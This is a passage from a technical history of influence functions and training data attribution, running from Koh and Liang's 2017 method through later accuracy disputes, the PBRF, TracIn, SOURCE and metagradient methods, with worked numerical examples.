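where yᵢ is the outcome, aᵢ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and e(x) is the probability of treatment. Say that a trial treats 50 of 100 patients at random, so that e is 0.5, and that a poor model predicts 10 for everyone when the treated patients average 12. The plug-in estimate is 10. The correction is 50 × 2/0.5, divided by 100, which is 2, so the corrected estimate is 12. James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao developed estimators of this type in 1994. Bonvini and colleagues (2021), in a *Comment on "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" by Leo Breiman*, discuss the relative merits of plug-in estimation and estimation that targets the effect directly.

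Statisticians who used influence functions to estimate treatment effects had no more use for a ranking of individual patients than Breiman did, so indifference to individual examples cannot by itself explain why machine learning researchers rarely used these functions. The statisticians used them to correct the bias in a flexible model's estimate of the treatment effect, and could derive the influence function by hand, without inverting a Hessian with a row for every model parameter. Researchers who wanted only a low test error could measure it directly on held-out data and had no such bias to correct.

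## Koh and Liang's 2017 method for larger models

By 2016, anyone who wanted to trace a prediction back to its training data could use numerical tools that others had developed to train models faster. Second derivatives help an optimiser choose its steps, so people working on training had spent more than twenty years looking for ways to use the Hessian without storing it. Koh and Liang combined several of these tools with automatic differentiation software to compute influence functions.

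### Multiplying by the Hessian

Pearlmutter's method, the oldest of the tools, uses the fact that moving the parameters a small distance r along a vector v changes the gradient by about r times Hv, where H is the Hessian. One can therefore estimate Hv by computing the gradient at the two points, subtracting, and dividing by r. For example, the function a²b has gradient (2ab, a²), which is (4, 1) at a = 1 and b = 2. With v = (1, 1) and r = 0.01, the gradient at the second point is (4.0602, 1.0201), so the estimate is (6.02, 2.01). The Hessian at the first point has rows (4, 2) and (2, 0), so the exact product is (6, 2).

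A smaller r improves the estimate until the rounding errors from subtracting two nearly equal numbers outweigh the gain. In *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, Pearlmutter avoided this problem by differentiating the gradient calculation with respect to r. Each line of the calculation gets a companion line that computes how fast its result changes as the parameters move along v. The companion lines roughly double the work of calculating the gradient. For one example and p parameters, the exact product therefore takes on the order of p operations, compared with p² for multiplying by a stored Hessian.

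Pearlmutter credited independent versions to Møller and to Paul Werbos, whose version dates from 1988. He also explained how to multiply a vector by the inverse Hessian using only Hessian-vector products, and noted that Werbos had seen this too. The uses he listed included the pruning method Optimal Brain Surgeon and predicting a network's error on new data. He would only have needed to multiply the resulting vector by a training example's gradient to get an influence function.

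### Conjugate gradients and damping

The inverse-Hessian-vector product H⁻¹v is the list of numbers t that minimises

½ tᵀHt − vᵀt,

because the gradient of this expression is Ht − v, which is zero when t = H⁻¹v. The method of conjugate gradients searches for the minimum in a series of steps. Each step takes one Hessian-vector product and moves in a direction chosen so that it does not undo the progress of earlier steps. For example, let H have 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let v = (1, 1). Starting from zero, the first step reaches (0.667, 0.667) and the second reaches the exact answer, (0.5, 1). With p parameters and no rounding error, the method finishes in at most p steps, and a much smaller number often gives a good approximation.

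Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, used this combination to train deep networks. Optimisation specialists had studied the approach for decades, but Martens knew of no serious application in machine learning, and standard implementations failed on neural networks. He made several changes and trained deep autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) better than the leading method of the time. Each update could require hundreds of Hessian-vector products, but training rarely took more than 200 updates.

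One change concerned damping, the small constant λ that Hassibi and Stork had added to the diagonal of their matrix. A network's loss is nearly flat in some directions, and dividing by a curvature close to zero produces a very large step. Suppose v has a component of 1 in each of three directions, with curvatures of 1, 0.001 and −0.005. Dividing by these curvatures gives 1, 1,000 and −200. The −200 has the wrong sign for a minimisation because the loss curves downwards in that direction. Adding λ = 0.01 to each curvature changes the results to 0.99, 91 and 200. Damping barely changes the step in the steep direction and shrinks it in the flat one. If λ is larger than the size of the most negative curvature, damping also gives the expression a minimum.

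Martens adjusted λ throughout training. After each update, he compared the actual fall in the loss with the fall predicted by the quadratic approximation, and raised λ if the prediction was poor. The same check on an influence calculation would require retraining the model without the example, which the calculation is meant to avoid. Koh and Liang interpret damping as a pull that keeps the new parameters near the old ones. A damped influence function therefore describes a slightly different change from the one deleting an example would cause, and the size of the difference depends on λ.

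Martens also preferred the Gauss–Newton approximation to the full Hessian. Matrix-vector products with it used about half the memory and ran nearly twice as fast, and it consistently gave better search directions, even where the full Hessian had no negative curvature. Koh and Liang kept the full Hessian and relied on damping.

### The recursive estimate

Every step of conjugate gradients uses all n training examples. Sampling a few new examples at each step would be quicker, but it would also change the matrix, and Martens found that the method breaks down if the matrix changes while it is running. *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, 2016) proposed an estimate of the inverse that tolerates such changes, designed for training convex models.

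Their estimate comes from the series

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + (I − H)³ + …,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The series is valid when every curvature of H lies between 0 and 1. Adding the terms one at a time is the same as starting from I and repeatedly applying the rule

new estimate = I + (I − H) × old estimate.

If the model has a single parameter, H is a number. For H = 0.5, the rule becomes 1 + 0.5 × the old estimate, and the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2, which is 1/0.5. The table compares this with a flatter and a steeper loss.

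| Step | H = 0.5 | H = 0.1 | H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.71 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 3.44 | −5 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 6.86 | 683 |
| True inverse | 2 | 10 | 0.333 |

At H = 3, the estimates grow without limit. Scaling the loss down solves this. Multiplying the loss by 0.1 reduces the curvature to 0.3, so the recursion converges to 3.33, and multiplying that result by 0.1 gives the correct 0.333. At H = 0.1, the estimates converge slowly. Let κ be the largest curvature of any single example divided by the smallest curvature of the whole loss. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem requires at least 2κ ln(4κ) steps, which is about 1,200 for κ = 100 and 212,000 for κ = 10,000. Nearly flat directions make κ large, so they are a problem for this method too.

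The recursion saves time by replacing H at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example. Suppose two examples have curvatures 0.2 and 0.8, so that H is 0.5. From an estimate of 1, the next estimate is either 1.8 or 1.2, which average to 1.5, as before. The average over many runs thus follows the exact recursion towards 2, but a single run keeps fluctuating around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.74. Averaging ten runs reduces this to about 0.23. In theory, Agarwal and colleagues needed to average a number of runs that grows with κ², but in their experiments a single run was often enough.

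To compute an influence, one applies the recursion to a vector v instead of the whole matrix. The estimate starts at v, and each step adds v to the old estimate and subtracts the product of one example's Hessian with that estimate. Agarwal and colleagues restricted the method to generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, where an example's Hessian is a number times xxᵀ for its input x. Multiplying by this matrix takes only a dot product and a rescaling. Koh and Liang used Pearlmutter's method for the multiplication, so they could apply the recursion to any model with second derivatives and still use on the order of p operations per step.

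In non-convex models, a single example can have negative curvature even if the average is positive. If two examples have curvatures of −0.5 and 1, the average is 0.25, but each draw of the first example multiplies the old estimate by 1.5, so individual runs can become very inaccurate. Koh and Liang dealt with this by adding damping and averaging the Hessians of a small batch of examples at every step.

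### One solve for each test point

In the formula for the influence on a test loss, −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), one could compute H⁻¹∇L(z) first, but that would require a separate solve for every training example. Since the Hessian is symmetric, the order of the calculation can change. Koh and Liang compute

s = H⁻¹ ∇L(z_test)

once, and then the influence of every training example is −s multiplied by that example's gradient. A single solve therefore serves the whole training set.

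With r runs of t steps each, the method takes on the order of np + rtp operations. In Koh and Liang's logistic regression on handwritten digits, n was 55,000, p was 7,840, r was 10 and t was 5,000. One test point therefore takes about 8 × 10⁸ operations, while forming and inverting the Hessian takes about 4 × 10¹², nearly 5,000 times as many. The ten runs used 50,000 Hessian-vector products, each on a single example, which is fewer than the 55,000 in one step of conjugate gradients on the full data. The advantage depends on having few test points, because with ten thousand the solves would take about as many operations as forming and inverting the Hessian once.

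The order of calculation also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Computing a leave-one-out error or a table of leverages requires applying H⁻¹ to every training example's gradient. A researcher in the 1990s using an iterative method would have needed n solves for this, whereas explaining one prediction requires only one. As interest in explanations grew after 2012, researchers gained a new reason to compute influence functions, and this use required much less computation.

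### Automatic differentiation

Pearlmutter derived his equations by hand for each type of network he considered, including recurrent networks and Boltzmann machines, whose units switch on and off at random. A researcher with a new design would have had to derive them again. Automatic differentiation software removes this work by recording a calculation as a graph of elementary operations and applying the chain rule to each one. *Estimating the Hessian by Back-propagating Curvature* (2012) mentions that automatic methods could already compute exact Hessian-vector products for any function written as such a graph.

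Koh and Liang had the software compute the gradient, multiply it by v to get a single number, and differentiate that number. For the function a²b and v = (1, 1), the number is 2ab + a². Its derivatives with respect to a and b are 2b + 2a and 2a. At a = 1 and b = 2, these are 6 and 2, the same product as before. In Theano, or in TensorFlow (released by Google in 2015), the user only has to specify the loss. Koh and Liang also promised code that would work with existing TensorFlow models.

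This convenience probably helped the method spread, but it only partly explains the timing. Researchers already had Theano, conjugate gradients and Pearlmutter's method in 2012, and they had never needed the software for logistic regression, whose derivatives are easy to write by hand. If conjugate gradients took 100 steps on the digit data, it would require about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations. An early 1990s computer doing a million operations a second would have needed 12 hours, which is slow but possible.

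### Two predecessors from 2016

Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues also returned to the subject in *Influence Sketching* (2016), which adapted Cook's distance to very large regressions at the security company Cylance. They wrote that influence scores had been "largely neglected in modern large-scale data analysis", perhaps because people saw them as a relic of small scientific experiments. They needed to decide which of more than two million computer files an expert should inspect. Automatic rules had labelled the files as safe or malicious, sometimes wrongly, and there were too few experts to check them all.

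Each file had almost 100,000 features. Refitting the model without a file could take about an hour, so testing every deletion would have taken more than two centuries on one machine. Cook's formula avoids the refitting but requires inverting a matrix with about 10¹⁰ entries. Wojnowicz and colleagues therefore multiplied the data by a random matrix, which replaced the features with far fewer random combinations of them. Multiplying by such a matrix roughly preserves the distances and angles between rows, so leverages computed from the reduced data can still identify unusual files. Reducing the features to 1,000, for instance, would shrink the matrix to be inverted to a million entries.

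Deleting a random tenth of the training files lowered the model's accuracy from 99.47 to 99.45 per cent, while deleting the same number of files with the highest influence scores lowered it to 90.24 per cent. The scores identified files that mattered as a group, but the test does not show how accurate each score was. The influential files were also especially likely to be mislabelled, and by inspecting them the team found malware that nobody had identified before.

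The other predecessor was *Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2016), a workshop paper by Gabriel Cadamuro, Ran Gilad-Bachrach and Xiaojin Zhu. According to Koh and Liang, the three started from a wrong prediction and looked for a small set of training labels that, if changed, would correct it. They solved this problem for numerical labels in least-squares regression and Gaussian processes, a related kernel method. In both models, once the settings are fixed, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the effect of changing a label is easy to calculate.

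Both groups wanted to know which examples were responsible for a model's behaviour, and they used models for which this was fairly easy to compute. Wojnowicz and colleagues had a practical need similar to Cook's, but their dataset had two million rows and his had sixteen.

### Checks against retraining

Koh and Liang first tested their estimates on the logistic regression for handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model had misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model 500 times, leaving out a different one of these images each time. The predicted changes in the test loss closely matched the actual ones, both with conjugate gradients and with the recursive estimate. A single run of the recursion gave noisier predictions, but they still correlated with the actual changes and were good at identifying the most influential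 images.

This model satisfied every assumption in the derivation, so the test mainly checked the numerical shortcuts and how well a derivative approximates the effect of deleting an image. The test also covered only images with high estimated influence, so it might have left out images whose influence the formula badly underestimated, as it does for the point (10, 5) in the five-point regression.

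The second model was a convolutional network, the standard type for images, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Koh and Liang trained it on a tenth of the digit images for 500,000 iterations. Another 500,000 iterations, each using the full training set, lowered its training loss from 0.146 to 0.120, which showed that it had not reached a minimum. Its Hessian also had directions of downward or zero curvature, so they added damping of 0.01. They then removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn, each time continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.90 in an early version of the paper and 0.86 in the final one.

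The result was encouraging for a network that violated two of the assumptions, but the test was narrow. The network had 2,616 parameters, fewer than half as many as the one Hassibi and Stork had pruned in 1993. Its full Hessian would fit in 27 MB, so Koh and Liang could have inverted it directly. They chose a small network because repeated retraining was slow. They also started each retraining from the existing parameters, which kept the new fit close to the old one, where the formula is most likely to hold. The test therefore didn't show how well the estimates would match retraining from scratch. A high correlation shows that the estimates were roughly proportional to the true changes, but they could all have been too small by the same factor.

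Their third test concerned the corner in the hinge loss of a support vector machine. Koh and Liang trained a linear machine to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. When they treated the loss as having no curvature at the corner, the formula greatly overestimated the effects of deletion. They then kept the trained machine but computed its influences with a smooth substitute for max(0, 1 − s),

t × ln(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

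where s is the label times the prediction, and a small t gives a close approximation. With t = 0.001, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the original hinge loss. The result did not depend much on t, since at t = 0.1, a hundred times larger, the correlation was still 0.91.

The one-weight machine from the kernel section helps to explain the improvement. There, the true influence is zero, but the usual formula can give 10. At the corner, the smooth loss with t = 0.001 has a slope of −0.5 and a curvature of 250. Dividing the size of the slope by the curvature gives an influence of 0.002, which is close to the true value. The high curvature reflects how strongly the other examples hold the weight in place.

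Koh and Liang suggested smoothing the corners in neural network units as well, but did not test this on their convolutional network, whose units were already smooth.

### Hospital readmissions and spam

Koh and Liang also tried influence functions on two practical tasks. For the first, they created a fault in a data set and tried to find its source. A logistic regression with 127 features predicted which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 3 of the 24 children under ten in the data had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set.

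The coefficients did not make the fault obvious, since more than ten other features had larger ones than the child indicator. Koh and Liang then chose one misclassified child and ranked the training patients by their influence on that prediction. The four children left in the training data each had dozens of times the influence of any other patient. The three who had returned to hospital made the prediction worse, while the fourth, who had not returned, improved it. A further derivative, which measures how the influence would change if a training patient's features were altered, pointed to the child indicator as the reason.

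Someone who already suspected a problem with age could have found it by comparing readmission rates across age groups. With influence functions, Koh and Liang did not need to guess the feature first. They also did not need any recent numerical method. The Hessian of this model has about 16,000 entries, and forming it takes about 3 × 10⁸ operations, or less than six minutes at a million operations a second. Pregibon's diagnostics had made similar calculations available for logistic regression in 1981. Koh and Liang's new step was to start from one wrong prediction and look for the training examples that had caused it.

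In the second task, Koh and Liang looked for wrong labels in a collection of emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of 4,147 training messages and fitted a logistic regression to the word counts. They then simulated a person who checks some of the messages and corrects any wrong labels. Checking the most influential messages first repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with those with the highest training loss, and both methods were better than choosing at random. They ran the experiment 40 times, each with a new random set of flipped labels.

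Without access to the test set, Koh and Liang ranked each message by its influence on its own loss. In linear regression with half the squared error as the loss, the estimated effect on a row's own loss of deleting that row is

eᵢ²hᵢ,

the squared residual times the leverage. This is the numerator of Cook's distance without the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ)². Training loss reflects only the residual and ignores the leverage. For this purpose, then, Koh and Liang had returned to something very close to Cook's original measure. Their comparison did not include the filters of Brodley and Friedl, so it remains unclear whether influence would have found the flipped labels faster than a vote among several classifiers.

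Koh and Liang also showed that small changes to training images, chosen with influence functions, could make a classifier get a particular test image wrong.

### The large image network

The largest network in the paper was Inception v3, the image-recognition model whose full Hessian would take petabytes to store. Koh and Liang used it to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each, and compared it with a support vector machine that used a Gaussian kernel on the pixels. They chose a picture of a fish that both models classified correctly.

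For the support vector machine, influence fell with distance in pixel space, almost to zero for images that looked very different. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction, and nearby dogs mostly harmed it. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception. The two most helpful images shared the distinctive markings of a clownfish, and the fifth most helpful was a dog, which a search for similar images would probably not have found. The comparison shows that two models can reach the same correct answer by relying on different parts of the training data, a difference that would not be visible in their test scores.

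Koh and Liang froze every layer of Inception except the last, so each image became a fixed list of features and training fitted only a logistic regression to those features. The influence calculation therefore dealt with a small, convex model and covered only the 1,800 new images. It could not trace a prediction to the much larger set of images used to train the frozen layers. Koh and Liang also did not compare these influences with the results of leave-one-out retraining. Across their experiments, they trained all the parameters of a tiny network but not of a large one.

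Koh and Liang also left open whether their method would be accurate for groups of examples. A hospital might ask how all its patients together affected a model, but removing so many at once could move the parameters too far for a derivative to be accurate. Cook had met a related difficulty in 1986, when he looked for groups of influential rows.

### Reception

Koh and Liang presented the work in August 2017 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which gave it the Best Paper Award (ICML, 2017). The award suggests that the judges thought the question important, which few people in the field seem to have done ten years earlier, but it doesn't show how accurate the estimates are. In March 2026 the website Paper Digest ranked the paper ninth among the most influential from the 2017 conference. The ranking is automated, so it is only a rough sign of lasting interest.

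Researchers now use the term "training data attribution" for the task of finding the training examples behind a model's behaviour. Some researchers used the method much as Koh and Liang had, on models small enough for the estimates to be plausible, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did in their study of decisions at a child maltreatment hotline. Others applied it to large networks trained in full, and tested whether the correlations found in a network of 2,616 parameters also held for those networks.

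## The dispute over accuracy in deep networks

After 2017, some researchers extended Koh and Liang's checks by removing large groups of examples instead of one at a time, and others did so by testing networks with up to 10,000 times as many parameters.

### Removing groups of examples

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, studied only logistic regression, whose loss is convex. They estimated how removing a group of training examples would affect a prediction by adding up the influences of the group's members. For each of five data sets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training data, and chose many of them to make this estimate inaccurate. In some groups, for instance, the examples shared a feature value, and in others they all moved one test prediction in the same direction.

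The sums were usually too small, often much too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order. The rank correlation, which compares only the orderings and equals 1 when they are identical, was between 0.89 and 0.99. Someone could therefore use the estimates to find out which of several data sources matters most.

Masking helps explain why the sums are too small. In the six-point regression with two copies of (10, 5), the influence function predicts that deleting one copy will raise the slope by 0.013, so the sum for both is 0.026. Deleting both actually raises the slope by 0.625. Each copy has a leverage of 0.479, and dividing 0.026 by 1 − 2 × 0.479 gives the right answer. Koh and colleagues derived a similar correction for identical copies of an example in a classifier. They also found that a single Newton step, which is Pregibon's one-step approximation applied to a group, came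 close to the true effect on most of their data sets, but this step requires a new matrix inverse for every group.

The correction can be large for one group and small for another, so influence may rank the groups in the wrong order. On artificial data, they constructed groups for which the influence had the opposite sign to the Newton step. They could not explain why the results were so much better on real data, and they left open whether the same would hold for neural networks.

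### Tests on deeper and wider networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) began with networks whose exact Hessian was small enough to invert, trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. They removed influential examples one at a time, continued training from the existing parameters as Koh and Liang had done, and compared the predicted and actual changes in the loss on one badly predicted flower.

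A network with one hidden layer of five units gave a rank correlation of 0.97 when trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse and needed damping, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the steepest curvature of the loss increased with depth. The recursive estimate of the inverse was only slightly less accurate than the exact inverse, so estimating the inverse was not the main problem.

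They then moved to standard image networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. The table gives the rank correlations between the estimates and the results of retraining, with the networks in order of increasing depth.

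| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlations fall as the networks get deeper. The benefit of weight decay is less clear, because three of the five networks did better without it on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 deletions, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 may be due to chance. The choice of test image also mattered. The correlation for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.36 to 0.09 for a test image with a typical loss.

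Basu and colleagues tested a small convolutional network of the kind Koh and Liang had used, and confirmed Koh and Liang's result for the most influential images. When they removed images lower in the ranking, at the 30th percentile, the correlations dropped considerably.

Basu and colleagues' largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and a ResNet50 with 25.5 million parameters. For two test images, they removed each of the 50 most influential training images in turn and trained for two more passes through the data. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects was below 0.15 for both test images. But when they continued training for two passes without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Removing one image in 1.2 million probably has a much smaller effect than that, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the estimates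 were right. They suggested removing groups of images to make the comparison more reliable.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of the poor agreement still unclear. They repeated the experiments and examined both the estimates and the procedures researchers use to validate them.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that the estimates were mostly accurate, but for a different quantity from the one researchers had been measuring. They connected retraining from scratch to the influence estimate by a chain of calculations that differ in one respect at a time:

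1. Retrain without the example, starting from the trained parameters instead of from scratch. A network's loss has many minima, so the two runs can end in different places. The difference is the warm-start gap.
2. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. Damping has the same effect in an influence function. This produces the proximity gap.
3. Replace the training loss with one for which the trained parameters are already optimal, so that further training no longer moves them. This produces the non-convergence gap.
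4. Replace the network's outputs with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one. This produces the linearisation error.
5. Compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product with the recursive estimate instead of exactly. This produces the solver error.

They deleted 20 random examples from each data set, one at a time, and measured how much the network's outputs on the training data changed at each step. The size of these changes depends on the scale of the outputs, so readers can compare values within a row of the table but not between rows.

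| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
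| Transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In the image networks, almost all of the disagreement comes from the first three steps. The transformer, a small version of the networks behind today's language models, has larger linearisation and solver errors, but they still make up only about 5 per cent of its row's total.

The large warm-start gaps conflict with a check by Basu and colleagues, who had found that retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters gave similar results. Bae and colleagues point out that earlier tests used strong weight decay or trained until convergence, which makes the two kinds of retraining more alike. They also found that linearisation error shrinks as a network gets wider. This is compatible with Basu and colleagues' finding that correlations fall in wider networks, because a correlation with retraining reflects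 all five sources of error. The two groups disagreed about depth, however, which had no strong effect in Bae and colleagues' study.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The calculation at the end of the third step is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θₛ be the trained parameters, whether or not training has finished, and let f(x, θ) be the network's output for input x. The PBRF for deleting z is the θ that minimises

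average over i of D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θₛ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on the deleted example, and the third keeps the parameters close to their original values. D is the Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a linear estimate made from the old one. If the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared distance between the two outputs, so it depends on the network's earlier predictions instead of the labels.

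For example, suppose a model estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 stops training at θ = 2, well short of the minimum at 4. Retraining to completion without the 10 gives θ = 2.5, so the deletion appears to raise θ by 0.5. But finishing the training on all five numbers would have raised θ by 2, and deleting the 10 would then have lowered it by 1.5. The PBRF with no damping minimises ½(θ − 2)² − ½(θ − 10)²/5 and gives θ = 0, a fall of 2. The influence function, with a gradient of −8 for the 10, gives a fall of 1.6. Both changes have the right sign, unlike the 0.5 rise from continuing to train without the 10.

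In neural networks, the influence estimates also matched the PBRF far better than they matched retraining. The table gives the ordinary correlations for changes in test loss on the digits.

| Network | With retraining from scratch | With retraining from trained parameters | With the PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
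| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With so few deletions, one or two extreme values can determine a correlation. The rank correlation between the influence estimates and retraining from scratch was 0.01 for the two-hidden-layer network, compared with −0.55 here. For LeNet, the estimates' rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52. Bae and colleagues deleted examples at random, while Basu and colleagues had deleted the ones with the largest estimated influence. Random deletions usually have smaller effects, which probably makes agreement with retraining look worse.

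Bae and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of extra training from the effect of deleting an example. They continued training twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. On the clothing images, this difference correlated with the influence estimates at 0.69, compared with 0.05 for a single continued run. Much of the apparent error therefore came from unfinished training.

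Researchers can compute the PBRF without training a network from scratch, so they can use it as a target to check whether a better solver gives better estimates. It also seems adequate for some practical tasks. When Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of their training digits, both the PBRF and the influence function helped find the mislabelled ones. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF as the target for language models.

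The high correlations are less impressive than they look, however, because the definition of the PBRF leaves out three of the five sources of disagreement. A close match shows only that the remaining two are small. A person deciding whether to drop a data source before the next training run, or asking whether a model would have made some claim without seeing a certain document, wants to know the effect of retraining from scratch, not the PBRF. The PBRF also depends on λ, which the researcher chooses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the original influence function as performing poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a remedy for its unrealistic assumptions.

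### Following the course of training

Another response was to drop the assumption that training ends at a minimum and study the steps the optimiser took. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, does this without a Hessian. A step of gradient descent on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, so to first order it lowers the test loss by η times the dot product of the two gradients, ∇L(z_test)ᵀ∇L(z). TracIn sums this quantity over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

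Suppose TracIn is applied with a learning rate of 0.1 and two checkpoints. At the first, the gradients are (2, 1) for the training example and (1, 1) for the test point. Their dot product is 3, which adds 0.3 to the score. At the second, the gradients are (0.5, 0) and (−0.4, 0.2). Their dot product is −0.2, which adds −0.02. The total is 0.28, a positive score, which means the example is helpful. An influence function uses gradients only from the final checkpoint. If the Hessian were the identity matrix, its score would mean the same example is harmful.

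TracIn does not account for how later training steps change the effect of an earlier one. In a direction with a curvature of 1, each later step at a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks an earlier shift in the parameters by a tenth. Less than 1 per cent of the shift is left after 50 steps, but TracIn still counts all of it. Basu and colleagues considered TracIn useful for explaining predictions, but noted that it cannot approximate the effect of leaving an example out, as an influence function can.

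Unrolling takes the later steps into account. If extra weight on z has shifted the parameters by δ, the next step turns this shift into (I − ηH)δ and adds a new shift of −η∇L(z) times the extra weight. Carrying this through the whole run gives the total effect. In a direction with constant curvature h and a constant gradient g, the effect after m steps is

−g × [1 − (1 − ηh)ᵐ] / h

per unit of weight. As m grows, this approaches −g/h, the influence function. After 1,000 steps with η = 0.1, a direction with a curvature of 1 has reached its limit. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the effect is 95g instead of 1,000g, which is close to the 91g that damping of 0.01 would give. A limited training time thus has much the same effect as damping, but the amount follows from the actual run.

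Exact unrolling requires the parameters and a Hessian-vector product at every training step. SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and three co-authors published in 2024, reduces the work by dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and the Hessian as roughly constant within each. Zhu and Cangelosi describe it as combining unrolling with the usual implicit derivation. They say it is more accurate when many parameter settings fit the data equally well and when training has several stages. SOURCE requires checkpoints from the training run, which a model's developers may not have saved or released.

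### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers now often compare these methods using the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. They retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data and record its loss on a test point each time. They then predict the loss for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The LDS is the correlation, usually the rank correlation, between the predicted and actual losses.

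For example, suppose a method predicts losses of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for four subsets, and the actual losses are 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.4. The method puts the middle two in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.8. Every prediction is at most half the actual loss, but this does not affect the rank correlation.

Removing a large part of the data changes a model more than removing one example does, so random variation between training runs obscures the effect less. But it still lowers the score, and even a perfect method may score below 1 unless the researcher averages several runs for each subset. Random subsets are also an easier test than some of the groups in the 2019 study, whose members all affected the model in the same way.

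### Differentiating through a whole training run

*MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, returned to exact unrolling. It treats the whole training run as a function that takes a weight for each of the n training examples and returns the loss on a test point. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the derivative of this function with respect to the weights, called the metagradient, has one entry per example. The predicted loss after removing any set of examples is the original loss minus their entries. The method still assumes that a derivative can approximate the effect of deleting examples, but it doesn't require training to reach a minimum or an inverse Hessian to be computed.

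The calculation works backwards from the end of training and needs the model as it was at every step. *GUILD* (2026) describes an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves only some of these models and rebuilds the others by repeating the updates since the last saved one. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a run of 10,000 steps would require storing about 200 models at a time instead of 10,000. Rebuilding the unsaved models takes about as much computation as training again, not counting the derivatives. Each test point also requires its own metagradient, so explaining a thousand predictions would mean going back through training a thousand times. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* tries to recover the metagradients for many test points together.

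A derivative is useful only if small changes in the weights lead to similar models, and ordinary training does not guarantee this. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) therefore changed the training procedures to make them "metasmooth", meaning that the metagradient predicts the model's behaviour under small changes. With these changes, it computed metagradients for models with up to 2 billion parameters and used them to select training data.

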